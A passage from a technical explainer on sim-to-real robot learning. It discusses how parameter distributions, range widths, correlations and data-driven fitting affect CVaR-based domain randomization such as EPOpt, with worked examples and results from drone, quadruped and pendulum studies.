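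Batista and colleagues compared simulation with field trials of a boat under 14 kinds of disturbance. A test of the tail objective would need deliberate variation of this sort. The boat reached its targets to within centimetres, and the controller coped well with the disturbances. The largest loss of performance came from the thruster model. They probed the signals inside the boat and found that a manufacturer's microcontroller limits how quickly the thrust commands can change, so the motors lag behind the policy's commands.

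## How does the choice of parameter distribution change the policy?

The level ε is a fraction of the draws from the parameter distribution P, so the same ε produces different policies for different distributions. Suppose a robot always does better on higher friction, and an engineer draws friction uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7, the limits Rajeswaran and colleagues set for the half-cheetah. The worst tenth of her draws lies below 0.34. If she widens the range to 0.1–0.9, the worst tenth lies below 0.18. EPOpt at ε = 0.1 would therefore learn a gait for a moderately slippery floor with the first range and for a very slippery floor with the second.

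Changing ε can't undo the effect of widening the range, because every tail of the wide range starts at 0.1. In this example, CVaR at ε = 0.1 on the narrow range equals the plain average over friction values from 0.30 to 0.34, so the engineer could get the same policy by using ordinary domain randomization on that interval. The tail objective's only advantage is that she doesn't have to find the hard settings herself.

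CVaR also has a general interpretation in terms of wrong probabilities. It is the lowest average return under any distribution Q that makes no setting more than 1/ε times as probable as P does:

CVaR_ε = min over Q of E[ J(π, p) ], with p drawn from Q and Q(p) ≤ P(p)/ε for every p.

At ε = 0.1, the average return stays at or above the CVaR even if some settings are ten times as probable as the engineer assumed. If she gave a group of settings a probability of one in a thousand, the objective covers a true probability of at most one in a hundred. It leaves out settings she gave zero probability, whatever the value of ε.

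### Which parameters should vary?

Adding a parameter to the ensemble changes how much the policy trains on bad values of the others. Suppose friction is normally distributed and the expected return changes linearly with it. In the worst tenth of simulators, friction is on average 1.755 standard deviations to the bad side of its mean. The engineer then adds motor delay, which is also normally distributed, varies independently of friction, and has twice the linear effect on the return per standard deviation. In the new worst tenth, delay is on average 1.57 standard deviations to the bad side of its mean, but friction is only 0.78.

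If k independent, normally distributed parameters have equal effects, each averages 1.755/√k standard deviations toward its bad side in the worst 10% of sampled models (ε = 0.1). At ε = 0.2 the average is 1.40/√k, so if all 21 parameters in Muratore and colleagues' ball-balancer ensemble had mattered equally, each would have averaged 0.31 standard deviations from its mean in the tail. Randomizing an influential parameter that the engineer already knows well therefore weakens the training on the ones she doesn't know.

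Experiments on the Laikago, a four-legged robot, show a similar loss of performance under the average objective. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained trotting and pacing policies in a single simulator without randomization, and the policies worked on the real robot. When the team randomized mass, inertia, motor gain and delay together, the trot's top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second.

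Another group had failed to transfer similar motions directly to the same robot. Xie and colleagues suspected two of that group's design choices, stiff motor control and a policy that did not receive the body's velocity. Their own policies also failed on the robot with either choice, even with randomization. Randomization did change what the policies could withstand in simulation. For pacing without velocity input, it raised the longest tolerable delay from 12 to 38 milliseconds. But it reduced the sideways push the robot could withstand from 22 to 13 newtons, and the extra mass it could carry from 18 to 9 kg, even though mass was one of the randomized parameters.

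The real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds, so this protection was of little use. A tail objective could make the problem worse. If long delays caused most of the bad episodes, the worst tenth would come mainly from simulators with delays near 20 milliseconds, the upper limit in training. Randomizing delay makes sense when the robot's delay is long. Xie and colleagues trained another policy with only the delay randomized, and that policy tolerated delays of 32 milliseconds instead of 17, both in simulation and on the robot.

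In *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) changed one parameter at a time for a Crazyflie, a very small four-rotor drone. They first trained with carefully measured values, then with ranges around those values. To imitate a bad measurement, they also trained with a value 30 per cent too high, with and without a range around it. The table gives the drone's average horizontal distance in metres from a figure-eight path in real flights. The thrust coefficient determines how much lift a rotor produces at a given speed.

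| Value used in training | Mass | Inertia | Thrust coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Measured, ±10% | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| Measured, ±30% | 0.066 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 30% too high | failed | 0.041 | 0.107 |
| 30% too high, ±30% | failed | 0.046 | 0.035 |

Adding a range around a well-measured value always made the tracking worse. When the value was wrong, adding a range removed most of the error for the thrust coefficient but did not help for mass, even though both ranges contained the true value. A range of ±30 per cent around a value that is 30 per cent too high runs from 0.91 to 1.69 times the true value, so the real drone is near the lower end.

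Which parameter was measured wrongly matters for the tail objective, which Chen and colleagues did not use. Weak rotors probably make a drone harder to fly, so with a uniform distribution the worst tenth for the thrust coefficient would run from 0.91 to 0.99 times the true value, close to the real drone. Extra mass probably makes it harder to fly too, so the worst tenth for mass would run from 1.61 to 1.69 times the true value, as far from the real drone as the range allows. EPOpt at the same ε could therefore help with one wrong measurement and harm with the other. Chen and colleagues flew one policy per setting, so we can't tell how much a second training run would have changed the results.

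In simulation, an engineer can find out which parameters matter by retraining the policy several times, each time without varying one group of them. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) did this for a policy that digs out obstacles. Success fell below 70 per cent when either the soil or the obstacles' properties were not varied in training, and to about 80 per cent when the camera was not. This test can only measure the importance of effects that the test simulators include.

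### How wide should the ranges be?

A wider distribution covers larger errors in the model but makes learning harder and can make the policy more conservative, according to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *One Net to Rule Them All* on two real racing drones, one 3-inch and one 5-inch. The drones flew a figure-eight course with seven gates and earned reward mainly for progress towards the next gate.

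Ferede and colleagues estimated each drone's parameters from flight data. They trained policies to maximise the average return while independently and randomly varying each parameter by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent of its estimated value. They then tested each policy in three real 12-second flights and repeated these flights in a simulator with the estimated values. The table gives the average rewards.

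| Range in training | 3-inch, simulator | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulator | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 8 | 99 | 13 |
| ±10% | 78 | 60 | 95 | 72 |
| ±20% | 70 | 56 | 90 | 71 |
| ±30% | 61 | 54 | 74 | 63 |

Policies trained without randomization had the highest rewards in simulation but almost the lowest possible rewards in real flights, where they passed only 5 to 13 gates. Widening the randomization range from ±10 to ±30 per cent narrowed the sim-to-real gap from 18 points to 7 on the smaller drone and from 23 to 11 on the larger one. The gap narrowed because the simulated reward fell faster than the real one, so a small gap is a poor guide to the best range.

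The ±10 per cent range, the narrowest tested above zero, gave the highest real-world rewards. The best range could be narrower, because the test included no ranges between 0 and 10 per cent. On the larger drone, ±10 and ±20 per cent were about equally good. The ±20 per cent range gave slightly less reward but took the drone through 48 or 49 gates per flight, compared with 46 or 47 for ±10 per cent.

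Widening the range had much the same effect as lowering ε. In 1,000 simulated episodes with the 5-inch drone's estimated values, the crash rate fell from 2.0 per cent with no range to 0.1 per cent with ±30 per cent, and the reward also fell. An engineer who switches from the average to the tail but keeps the same ranges therefore makes an already cautious policy more cautious. For a single parameter with a uniform range of ±30 per cent, the worst tenth contains only errors of 24 to 30 per cent, compared with 8 to 10 per cent for a range of ±10 per cent. Ranges that work well with the average objective may be too wide for EPOpt, but these flights don't show whether they are, because they all used the average.

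Whether a robot needs any randomization depends on the machine and the simulator. Unlike the Laikago, the robot in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) vibrated strongly and fell at once when its policy had trained without randomization, though in simulation this kind of policy had survived about as often as the randomized ones. The researchers had also switched off the noise in that training, so it's unclear whether the missing noise or the fixed physics caused the failure.

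Training on a parameter range that covers the test conditions does not guarantee good results under those conditions. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared four range widths on simulated tasks. Training on a narrow range often gave better results than training on fixed physics, but widening the range further could reduce the gain. When the test physics moved away from the centre of the training ranges, the two widest ranges overlapped with the test conditions but did not consistently beat the narrower ones.

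*AffordSim* (2026) found a similar limit for object positions. A real robot had to pick up a banana that could lie anywhere in a 10 cm window. The best model tested succeeded in 30 per cent of trials when trained with a 10 cm window, 50 per cent with 20 cm and 40 per cent with 30 cm. Each setting had ten trials, so the drop from 50 to 40 per cent is a single trial. The number of training demonstrations also rose with the window, from 300 at 10 cm to 1,200 at 20 cm, which may explain the improvement.

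Researchers often choose parameter ranges by judgement. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its ranges "were not extensively tuned" and were meant to cover plausible variations broadly. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the system first, then randomizing around the remaining uncertainty. The Crazyflie results support this approach, since randomizing parameters that were already well measured only made tracking worse.

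### Where the probability lies within a range

Two distributions with the same limits can have different tails. For the half-cheetah's friction, Rajeswaran and colleagues used a normal distribution cut off at 0.3 and 0.7. If low friction is the hard case, the worst tenth of this distribution lies below 0.38 and has an average friction of 0.35. With a uniform distribution over the same range, the worst tenth would lie below 0.34 and average 0.32.

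For a parameter that might be wrong by a large factor, the choice of scale has a much larger effect. Suppose an engineer knows only that a joint's damping lies between 0.1 and 10. If she draws it uniformly, 91 per cent of the values are above 1, compared with half if she draws its logarithm uniformly. If low damping makes the task harder, the worst tenth of the values lies below 1.09 under the uniform distribution and below 0.16 under the log-uniform one. Both distributions are reasonable ways to express ignorance. The choice also matters under the average objective, but there every value in the range contributes to the update. Once EPOpt had switched to ε = 0.1, it would never train on a damping of 2 under either distribution.

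For a fixed tail fraction, adding easy simulators to the ensemble concentrates CVaR on the hardest of the others. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) trained a 100 kg humanoid with random disturbances to its joint torques in only half of the simulators. It maximised the average return rather than CVaR, and describes the undisturbed half as necessary for learning a proper gait.

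If the policy earned good returns in every simulator in the undisturbed half of such a mixture, CVaR at ε = 0.2 would update it using only the worst two fifths of the disturbed simulators. EPOpt's initial phase at ε = 1 would still include the undisturbed ones, but the policy might lose its proper gait after the switch to ε = 0.2.

### What if parameters vary together?

Researchers usually draw each parameter separately. *Humanoid SRL* (2026) draws its parameters independently at the start of each episode unless it specifies otherwise. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) scaled a drone's mass, inertia and motor response times by separate factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Xie and colleagues varied mass from 0.8 to 1.2 times its normal value and inertia from 0.5 to 1.5 times. If those draws were independent, a simulated robot could have 20 per cent more mass but half the inertia, which would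 require its mass to sit about a third closer to the centre.

The tail can consist almost entirely of such combinations. Suppose an engineer doesn't know her drone's mass or its thrust coefficient, but has seen how fast the rotors turn when it hovers. That fixes the ratio of the two quite accurately, so if the mass is higher than she thinks, the thrust coefficient must be higher as well. Let x be the error in the thrust coefficient and y the error in the mass, each measured in standard deviations, with a correlation of 0.9. Both are normal, and the expected return is

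J = 100 + 10(x − y).

| | Independent draws | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the return | 14.1 | 4.5 |
| CVaR at ε = 0.1 | 75.2 | 92.2 |
| Average x and y in the worst tenth | −1.24 and +1.24 | −0.39 and +0.39 |

If mass and rotor strength are drawn independently, the worst tenth of drones are heavy with weak rotors, a combination the hover test has already ruled out. Under the correlated distribution, only about one drone in 40,000 would fall in that tail. With independent draws, EPOpt would therefore optimize the policy entirely for drones that almost certainly don't exist.

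Independent draws can also make the tail too mild. A robot's joints tend to wear together, so a robot with a stiff knee probably has a stiff hip. If x and y are standard normal errors in the two joints' friction and the return is 100 − 10(x + y), the CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 75.2 with independent draws but 65.8 with a correlation of 0.9. The correlation lowers the CVaR because it makes robots with both joints badly worn much more common than they are in an ensemble of independent draws.

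*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that implausible or inconsistent parameter combinations can teach a policy the wrong invariances, and recommends building dependencies between parameters into the distribution. One way is to choose parameters that already include these dependencies. Ferede and colleagues' simulator uses thrust per unit of mass, which prevents it from accidentally combining a heavy drone with weak rotors.

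Parameters can also be drawn as a shared value plus small individual differences. For a general policy meant to fly both drones, Ferede and colleagues drew a common value between 200 and 800 for the four motors' effect on roll, then let each motor differ from it by up to 50. The common value varied far more than ±30 per cent, but the four motors stayed similar. In the simulators with estimated values, the general policy scored 70 on the 3-inch drone and 77 on the 5-inch one, compared with 61 and 74 for the policies with ±30 per cent and separate draws. Separate draws produce many lopsided drones, which may explain why those policies were slower.

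The advantage disappeared in real flights, where the general policy scored 49 and 61 and the others 54 and 63. The general policy also crashed in 5.4 per cent of simulated episodes on the smaller drone, while the other policy did not crash. The general policy's distribution may have made the motors too similar. The estimated values for the smaller drone's four motors ranged from 479 to 650, and no single value is within 50 of both ends of that range.

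The test distribution also matters. Haridevan and colleagues found that a simulated drone balancing a pole earned an average reward of 643 when trained with randomization and 440 without, but the test episodes also had randomized physics. If the test parameters were drawn independently of each other too, the scores reflected robustness to unrealistic combinations as much as to realistic ones.

### Settings that no policy can handle

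A wide range of parameters may include robots that cannot do the task. Suppose the motor is too weak for any policy in a tenth of the draws, so the return there is 0, and returns are higher in all other draws. At ε = 0.1, CVaR averages the return over only the failing draws, so the objective is 0 for every policy and training cannot improve it.

The same happens whenever the impossible fraction q is at least ε, as may have been the case in Packer and colleagues' MountainCar task. Chance helps a little when q = ε = 0.1, because the number of impossible simulators in a batch of 240 varies around 24, and on average about two of the 24 episodes in the update come from possible settings. With q = 0.15 and the same ε, only about one batch in a hundred includes any such episodes in the update.

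In practice, the returns in the impossible settings may differ slightly, which can be worse than no signal. A simulated hopper with a motor too weak for hopping might still earn the bonus for staying upright by standing still. The policy doesn't receive the motor's strength as an input, so training on weak motors could teach it to stand still with strong ones too.

One remedy is to trim impossible settings from the range. This loses nothing, because no policy would work on a real robot with those parameters. But these settings are hard to recognise, because a policy trained on the whole ensemble may fail at a setting where a specialised policy would succeed. Removing that setting would remove the kind of case that the tail objective is meant to handle. The engineer can check by training a policy on the suspect setting alone, although a failure may only mean that the training was too short.

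Another remedy is to raise ε. If ε is larger than q, the tail contains all the impossible settings plus some possible ones, which make up the worst fraction

(ε − q)/(1 − q)

of the possible settings. With q = 0.1, ε = 0.19 gives the worst tenth of them. This works without identifying the impossible settings, but more than half of the episodes in each update still come from them. The engineer also has to know q. If it is really 0.02, ε = 0.19 gives the worst 17 per cent, a milder objective than she intended.

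A third approach is to rank settings by regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the policy's own:

regret(π, p) = J*(p) − J(π, p), where J*(p) = max over all policies π′ of J(π′, p).

The program then minimises the average regret over the fraction ε of settings where regret is highest. An impossible setting has zero regret, so it falls outside that fraction. One example has ten equally likely motor strengths and two policies.

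| Motor strength | Best achievable | Fast policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight strongest | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Second weakest | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| Weakest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The remedies compare the two policies as follows.

| Objective | Fast policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at ε = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at ε = 0.1, weakest motor removed | 20 | 60 |
| CVaR at ε = 0.2 | 10 | 30 |
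| Highest tenth of regret (lower is better) | 50 | 20 |

All three remedies rank the careful policy higher, but further training would change it differently under each. Its regret is highest on the eight strong motors, where it scores 20 points less than it could, so minimising regret would make it faster there. CVaR with the weakest motor removed would instead improve it on the second-weakest motor, where only 10 points are left to gain. Minimising regret therefore often produces a less cautious policy than CVaR does. An engineer whose robot breaks when it falls may prefer CVaR with the trimmed range.

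Regret also takes a lot of computation to estimate, because J*(p) is unknown. Training a specialised policy for each of 240 new simulators per iteration is impractical, and even a fixed grid with five values for each of four parameters would need 625 policies. Training a single policy that receives p as an input, which is possible in simulation, would take less computation. However, wherever this policy had learned badly, its low return would be mistaken for the best achievable, and the estimated regret would be too low. This is a real risk. When Ferede and colleagues gave their drone policy the true parameters as inputs, its performance did not clearly improve. They suspect that it may have needed longer training or a different way of presenting the parameters.

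## How is the distribution set, with and without data from the robot?

An engineer who sets the parameter distribution by judgement may centre it on the wrong values or make it too wide. Recordings from the robot can correct both mistakes, and EPOpt includes a procedure for this. Later methods use robot data in other ways, or widen the distribution step by step in simulation.

### How EPOpt revises its distribution

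EPOpt alternates between training and measuring. After training a policy on the current distribution P, Rajeswaran and colleagues run it for one episode on the target, the system on which it finally has to work, and record every state and action. The program then revises P in four steps:

1. Draw many parameter settings p_i, either from P or from some other distribution D.
2. For each setting, calculate how probable the recorded episode would be in a simulator with those parameters.
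3. Give each setting a weight that rises with this probability.
4. Fit a normal distribution to the weighted settings and use it as the new P.

The weights come from Bayes' rule:

w_i ∝ [ product over t of Prob(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, p_i) ] · P(p_i)/D(p_i).

The product is the probability of the recorded episode, and the ratio corrects for drawing from D instead of P. Suppose the program draws torso masses of 5, 6, 7 and 8, all equally likely beforehand. For each mass it adds up the squared prediction errors over the episode and divides by the noise variance, which gives 14, 10, 6 and 8. With normal noise, the probability of the episode is proportional to exp(−sum/2), so the weights are about 1, 9, 66 and 24 per cent. The new distribution has a mean of 7.1 and a standard deviation of 0.6.

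A simulator without noise would give the recording zero probability at every parameter setting that was even slightly wrong. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore rely on randomness in the simulated transitions, which also represents sensor errors. The assumed amount of noise determines how fast the distribution narrows.

The EPOpt paper tests the procedure on a hopper whose torso mass and ground friction were far from the values that the initial distribution made likely. After 5 episodes on this target, the hopper completed episodes without falling (a return above 2,500). After 10, the distribution matched the target accurately, and after 11, EPOpt had found a good policy. The paper estimates that TRPO, learning on the target from a random network, would have needed more than 20,000 episodes.

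The target in this test was a simulator that some combination of mass and friction reproduced exactly, which is not possible with a real robot. The comparison with TRPO also counts only episodes on the target, so it leaves out all of EPOpt's training in simulation. A policy trained on the initial ensemble and then improved directly on the target would have been a more informative baseline. The test didn't compare levels of ε, so it gives little evidence of what the tail objective adds to the fitting.

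The update was fast and reliable unless P gave the true parameters a very low probability. Suppose P for the torso mass is normal with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the true mass is 12. Of 1,000 draws from P, on average only 0.2 fall within half a standard deviation of the true mass, so most sets of 1,000 contain no draws there for the program to weight. Drawing uniformly between 3 and 15 puts about 125 draws in that range. Each starts with a small weight because of the ratio P/D, but a long recording can easily outweigh this. Rajeswaran and colleagues used uniform draws in their test for this reason.

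If P gives the true value a probability of exactly zero, its weight stays at zero whatever the recording shows, because P(p_i) is a factor in the weight. Uniform sampling also needs more draws as the number of parameters grows. If the values that fit the recording span a tenth of each range, one draw in 100 is useful with two parameters and one in 10,000 with four.

### Learning the distribution from simulated examples

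Many simulators return a next state but not its probability. Likelihood-free inference doesn't need these probabilities because it learns from examples how parameters affect behaviour. *BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) draws parameters from a uniform distribution, runs a policy in the simulator with each draw, and reduces each run to a few statistics, such as the average change in each state variable and how strongly these changes correlate with the actions. A network learns to predict the parameters from these statistics, and outputs a weighted mixture of normal distributions rather than a single estimate. Given the statistics of the robot's own recordings, it outputs the distribution to train the policy on.

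A mixture can represent parameters that depend on each other. In a cart-pole test, the recordings were consistent with both a long, light pole and a short, heavy one, and the fitted distribution had a peak for each. Drawing length and mass independently would lose this dependence.

The "real" recordings in these tests also came from simulators, so Ramos and colleagues knew the true parameter values and could check how much probability density the fitted distribution gave them. The table compares that density with the density under the initial uniform distribution, using a geometric average over five runs. The two columns show results for two versions of the network.

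| Parameter | Random features | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Friction under a sliding puck | 9.8 times | 7.4 times |
| Mass of the cart's pole | 5.0 times | 3.6 times |
| Length of the cart's pole | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| Length of the acrobot's second link | 0.9 times | 0.5 times |

The fit was much better than the original guess for friction, but slightly worse for the acrobot's link. It was no better for the pole's length, probably because a change in mass can offset a change in length. Training on a poor fit concentrates practice on simulated robots whose parameters differ from the real robot's.

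They then trained policies for a simulated Fetch arm to maximise the average return over the fitted distribution. In one task, the arm pushed an object that was always within reach. Training on the uniform distribution already worked very well for this task, because the policy could correct its mistakes. In the other task, the arm slid a puck to a target beyond its reach, usually with one shot. The right shot depends on the friction, so a policy trained on the uniform distribution did badly across the whole range of friction values, while one trained on the fitted distribution did better near the true value.

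Muratore and colleagues favour the same approach with normalizing flows, which are more flexible networks, as in neural posterior domain randomization. They argue that these networks can identify distributions with several peaks under very mild assumptions.

### Matching motions and tuning for return

SimOpt, which Chebotar and colleagues introduced in 2018, runs the current policy on the robot and in the simulators, moves a normal distribution towards the settings whose motions look most like the robot's, retrains the policy, and repeats. Ramos and colleagues report that this worked well for swinging a peg into a hole and opening a cabinet drawer, but they object that a normal distribution can't represent complicated dependencies, such as the two kinds of pole.

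The engineer ultimately wants a high return, though, and a simulator can match a motion well in ways that don't matter for the task. Bayesian domain randomization, the method in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, therefore tunes the distribution for real return. The program picks a mean and a width for each parameter, trains a policy in simulation, runs it on the robot and records the return. It then uses a statistical model of how the return depends on the means and widths to choose the next distribution. The first experiment used a simulated target to test whether the distribution settled on the known true values. The next ones compared the method with SimOpt and a fixed uniform distribution on the real Furuta pendulum and the ball-in-a-cup arm. Vuong and colleagues (2019) also optimised the distribution directly for real-world return.

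Tuning by return uses robot data inefficiently. From an episode of 1,000 steps, EPOpt's update uses 1,000 transitions, while this search uses only one number, the return. The search also requires a full training run for every new distribution. But it can find a distribution that produces a good policy without resembling the robot, which could be useful when no parameter setting reproduces the robot.

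### Widening the ranges in simulation

Automatic domain randomization, which OpenAI developed for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube, needs no robot data. Training starts with narrow ranges, and the program widens each one when the policy meets a performance criterion within the current range. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) describes this as turning randomization into a curriculum, since the policy faces harder physics only once it can handle easier physics. DORAEMON turns the same idea into an optimisation problem, maximising the distribution's entropy, a measure of its spread, while keeping the policy's success rate above a set level.

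These methods widen the ranges only as far as the policy can handle, so they rarely fill the ensemble with robots that cannot do the task. But that limit doesn't depend on how uncertain the engineer is about the robot, so if the task is easy, the ranges can grow far beyond any plausible robot. In Ferede and colleagues' drone flights, a program that kept widening while the drone still flew would have gone past the best range tested.

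Xu and Tran gradually widened their cart-pole's parameter ranges around measured values. With this method, the engineer still has to decide how far to widen them. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) adds that automatic widening affects only the parameters that somebody chose to randomize.

### What fitting to recorded data can guarantee

SimOpt and the search by return are risky because they keep sending new policies to the robot while the distribution may still be wrong. Offline domain randomization fits the distribution once, to existing recordings. The best-known example, DROPO (Tiboni and colleagues, 2023), chooses the mean and covariance of a normal distribution that make the recorded transitions most probable. *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) reports that DROPO transferred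 better than BayesSim and uniform randomization on standard benchmarks.

Their paper, which also circulates as *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, asks when such a fit finds the truth. The fit solves

maximise over μ and Σ: sum over transitions of log E[ Prob(s′ | s, a, p) ], with p drawn from N(μ, Σ).

Fickinger and colleagues assume the following:

- The real robot belongs to the simulator class, so some setting p* reproduces it exactly.
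- The possible means and covariances lie within known bounds.
- The probabilities of the next state are bounded and change continuously with p.
- Every recorded transition has at least some minimum probability under every candidate distribution.
- Only the distribution concentrated entirely on p* reproduces the robot's transitions.

Under these assumptions, the fitted mean converges to p* and the covariance to zero as the recordings accumulate. The continuity assumption only requires the probabilities to change smoothly with quantities such as mass and friction, so a walking robot can satisfy it even though contact with the ground makes its motion change abruptly with its position. The fourth assumption excludes ordinary normal noise, so there is also a proof of convergence under a weaker one.

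They also compare the loss of return on the real robot with that of uniform randomization. For a class of M candidate simulators, the upper bound on the loss is smaller by a factor of up to order M. Both bounds are worst-case, so the actual losses may differ much less. The policies in the theorem can also use the whole history of an episode, whereas EPOpt's network takes only the current state as input.

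Real robots break the first assumption. If the robot is outside the class, the fit converges to the best approximation within it, and the loss grows by at most 4H²Δ. Here H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and Δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the robot's next-state probabilities and the fitted model's. The loss in a 1,000-step episode can never exceed 1,000, so the bound is informative only if Δ is below 0.00025. An unmodelled effect would usually make Δ larger than that.

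### Why a fitted distribution can be too narrow

A covariance of zero is correct once the data have determined every parameter, but dangerous when there are few recordings. The objective that Fickinger and colleagues analyse can produce a zero covariance even then, because the expectation is inside the sum over transitions, so each transition effectively gets its own draw of the parameters. The fitted width then measures how much the physics seems to vary from step to step, which is zero for a robot with fixed parameters.

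Suppose an engineer measures a fixed friction coefficient ten times, with noise of known standard deviation σ, and fits a normal distribution of width s to the coefficient. This model predicts a variance of s² + σ² among the measurements, so the best-fitting s² is the observed variance minus σ², or zero if that is negative. Because the friction is fixed, the observed variance is close to σ². In about 65 per cent of such data sets it is below σ², so the fitted width is zero. The fitted mean is still typically wrong by σ/√10, or 0.32σ.

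To prevent this collapse, Fickinger and colleagues proposed E-DROPO, which adds an entropy bonus to the fit. The entropy of a normal distribution falls without limit as its width goes to zero, so the bonus keeps the width positive. On a simulated lifting task, E-DROPO had a lower estimation error than DROPO. However, the width now depends partly on the size of the bonus, which the engineer cannot determine from the recordings.

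EPOpt's update treats the parameters as fixed for the whole episode, so the width of the resulting distribution measures uncertainty about their values, provided that the errors at different steps are independent. These errors are often correlated. If a wrong friction model pushes the predictions in the same direction for 100 steps at a time, an episode of 1,000 steps contains about ten independent errors. Because the update treats all 1,000 errors as independent, the distribution is about √100 = 10 times too narrow.

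An error in the fitted mean matters more when training relies on the tail than when it targets the average. For example, low friction might be the hard case, and the fitted mean might be 0.50 when the robot's true friction is 0.40.

| Fitted standard deviation | Average friction in the worst tenth | Average friction in the worst thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (realistic) | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 (overconfident) | 0.46 | 0.43 |

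With the realistic width, EPOpt at ε = 0.1 trains on floors like the real one, but with the overconfident width, it trains on floors that are too easy even at ε = 0.001. As the width goes to zero, CVaR at every ε approaches the average, so optimizing CVaR becomes the same as optimizing average performance. A well-calibrated fit also brings CVaR closer to the average as data come in, but it does so because the data have reduced the uncertainty.

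An engineer can guard against too narrow a fit by resampling the episodes, refitting to each resample, and using the refits as an ensemble, like that of Guo and colleagues. Because each episode is included or left out as a whole, errors that persist within an episode are no longer treated as many independent errors. Resampling can't reveal an error that is the same in every episode.

She could also mix the fit with her original, wide distribution. Suppose a tenth of the simulators come from the wide one, and half of these are harder than everything in the fit. These harder simulators make up only 5 per cent of the ensemble, so they would hardly affect training for the average. But they fill half of the tail at ε = 0.1 and all of it at ε = 0.05. The policy therefore still trains on cases that the fit has ruled out, and it keeps some of the caution that measuring was meant to remove.

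### What a cautious policy fails to measure

The data also depend on the policy that collects them. If a hopper moves too carefully to slip, its data give a lower bound on the floor's friction but no upper bound. Fickinger and colleagues prove that when the recordings do not cover the informative situations, the fit converges to a set of distributions that explain the data equally well. That set can include a narrow distribution around the wrong friction, and the maximum-likelihood objective does not penalize that choice. Bayes' rule keeps the prior's spread over values that the data cannot distinguish, which is safer for a method that trains on the tail.

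EPOpt collects its robot data with its robust policy, so a cautious gait could leave friction uncertain, and that uncertainty would then keep the gait cautious. Running a separate set of more vigorous motions would break this cycle, at some risk to the robot. Muratore and colleagues suggest that inference over both the parameters and the policy could lead to dual control, in which a controller chooses its actions partly to learn about the system.

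### How much randomization is worth keeping after measurement?

If measurement removes most of the uncertainty, the engineer may not need a wide ensemble. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested this on a pendulum with unknown mass and length, again with a second simulator in place of the robot. They varied the number of recordings and the width of the training range around the estimate, with ten training runs for each combination. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

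Without recordings, the average return was between −771 and −717, however wide the randomization range was. Even a uniform distribution over all plausible values, including the true ones, scored −749. With ten recordings and no randomization, the average return was −344. When recordings were available, randomizing by ±20 per cent around the estimate lowered the return by 18 to 35 points, and randomizing by ±50 per cent lowered it by 165 to 198.

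Training on the estimate alone is the most overconfident fit possible, but it did no visible harm here, even though the estimates weren't very accurate. After 50 recordings, their average distance from the true values was still 0.64, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess. The returns at ten recordings were good on average and varied little between training runs, so none of them failed badly.

Rizvi and Tomar limit the result to cases like theirs, with two unknown parameters and a simulator class that contains the truth. They point to AdaptSim, which adapts the simulator to the task and can beat exact matching when part of the gap is irreducible. The returns levelled off after about five recordings with low-noise sensors, but took closer to fifty with noisy ones. A wider range did help when there were no recordings and the true pendulum was much heavier and longer than the initial guess.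 A tail objective might also have helped in that case, since a heavy pendulum is hard to swing up with limited torque, but all of these policies were trained for the average.

### Which of these methods have used CVaR?

EPOpt combines fitting with a tail objective by training on the worst fraction of the most recently updated distribution. The other methods described here maximise an average over the distribution they fit or widen, an objective that BayesSim and the analysis of offline randomization state explicitly.

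CVaR could easily replace the average in BayesSim or DROPO, since the policy training only needs draws from the fitted distribution. But the quality of the fit would matter more, because most of the training data would come from the edge of the distribution, where the fit is least certain.

Bayesian domain randomization already searches over distributions, so adding a tail objective would partly duplicate the search. Training on the tail of a wide range can amount to training for the average on a narrower one, and the search can find that narrower range without a tail objective if the resulting policy does better on the robot. However, the search would tune the range only to the robot used in the trials, in its condition at the time.

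Automatic domain randomization could use CVaR to decide when to widen the parameter range. If the criterion is an average success rate of 90 per cent over the current range, a policy can pass while failing in all of the worst tenth of the simulators. Requiring a minimum CVaR at ε = 0.1 would prevent widening until the policy succeeds in some of those simulators.

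## What happens when the real robot lies outside the ensemble?

CVaR gives no guarantee for a robot that the ensemble cannot reproduce. A policy trained on the ensemble's worst cases may still cope with such a robot, as one did in a simulated test by Rajeswaran and colleagues. But the caution that helps a policy handle one physical effect missing from the simulator can make another missing effect worse.

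### What CVaR promises inside the support

Suppose the robot's true parameters are a random draw from P and the simulator is otherwise right. At most a fraction ε of draws have an expected return below the VaR, and the CVaR is never higher than the VaR. Therefore

Prob[ J(π, p) ≥ VaR_ε ] ≥ 1 − ε, and VaR_ε ≥ CVaR_ε.

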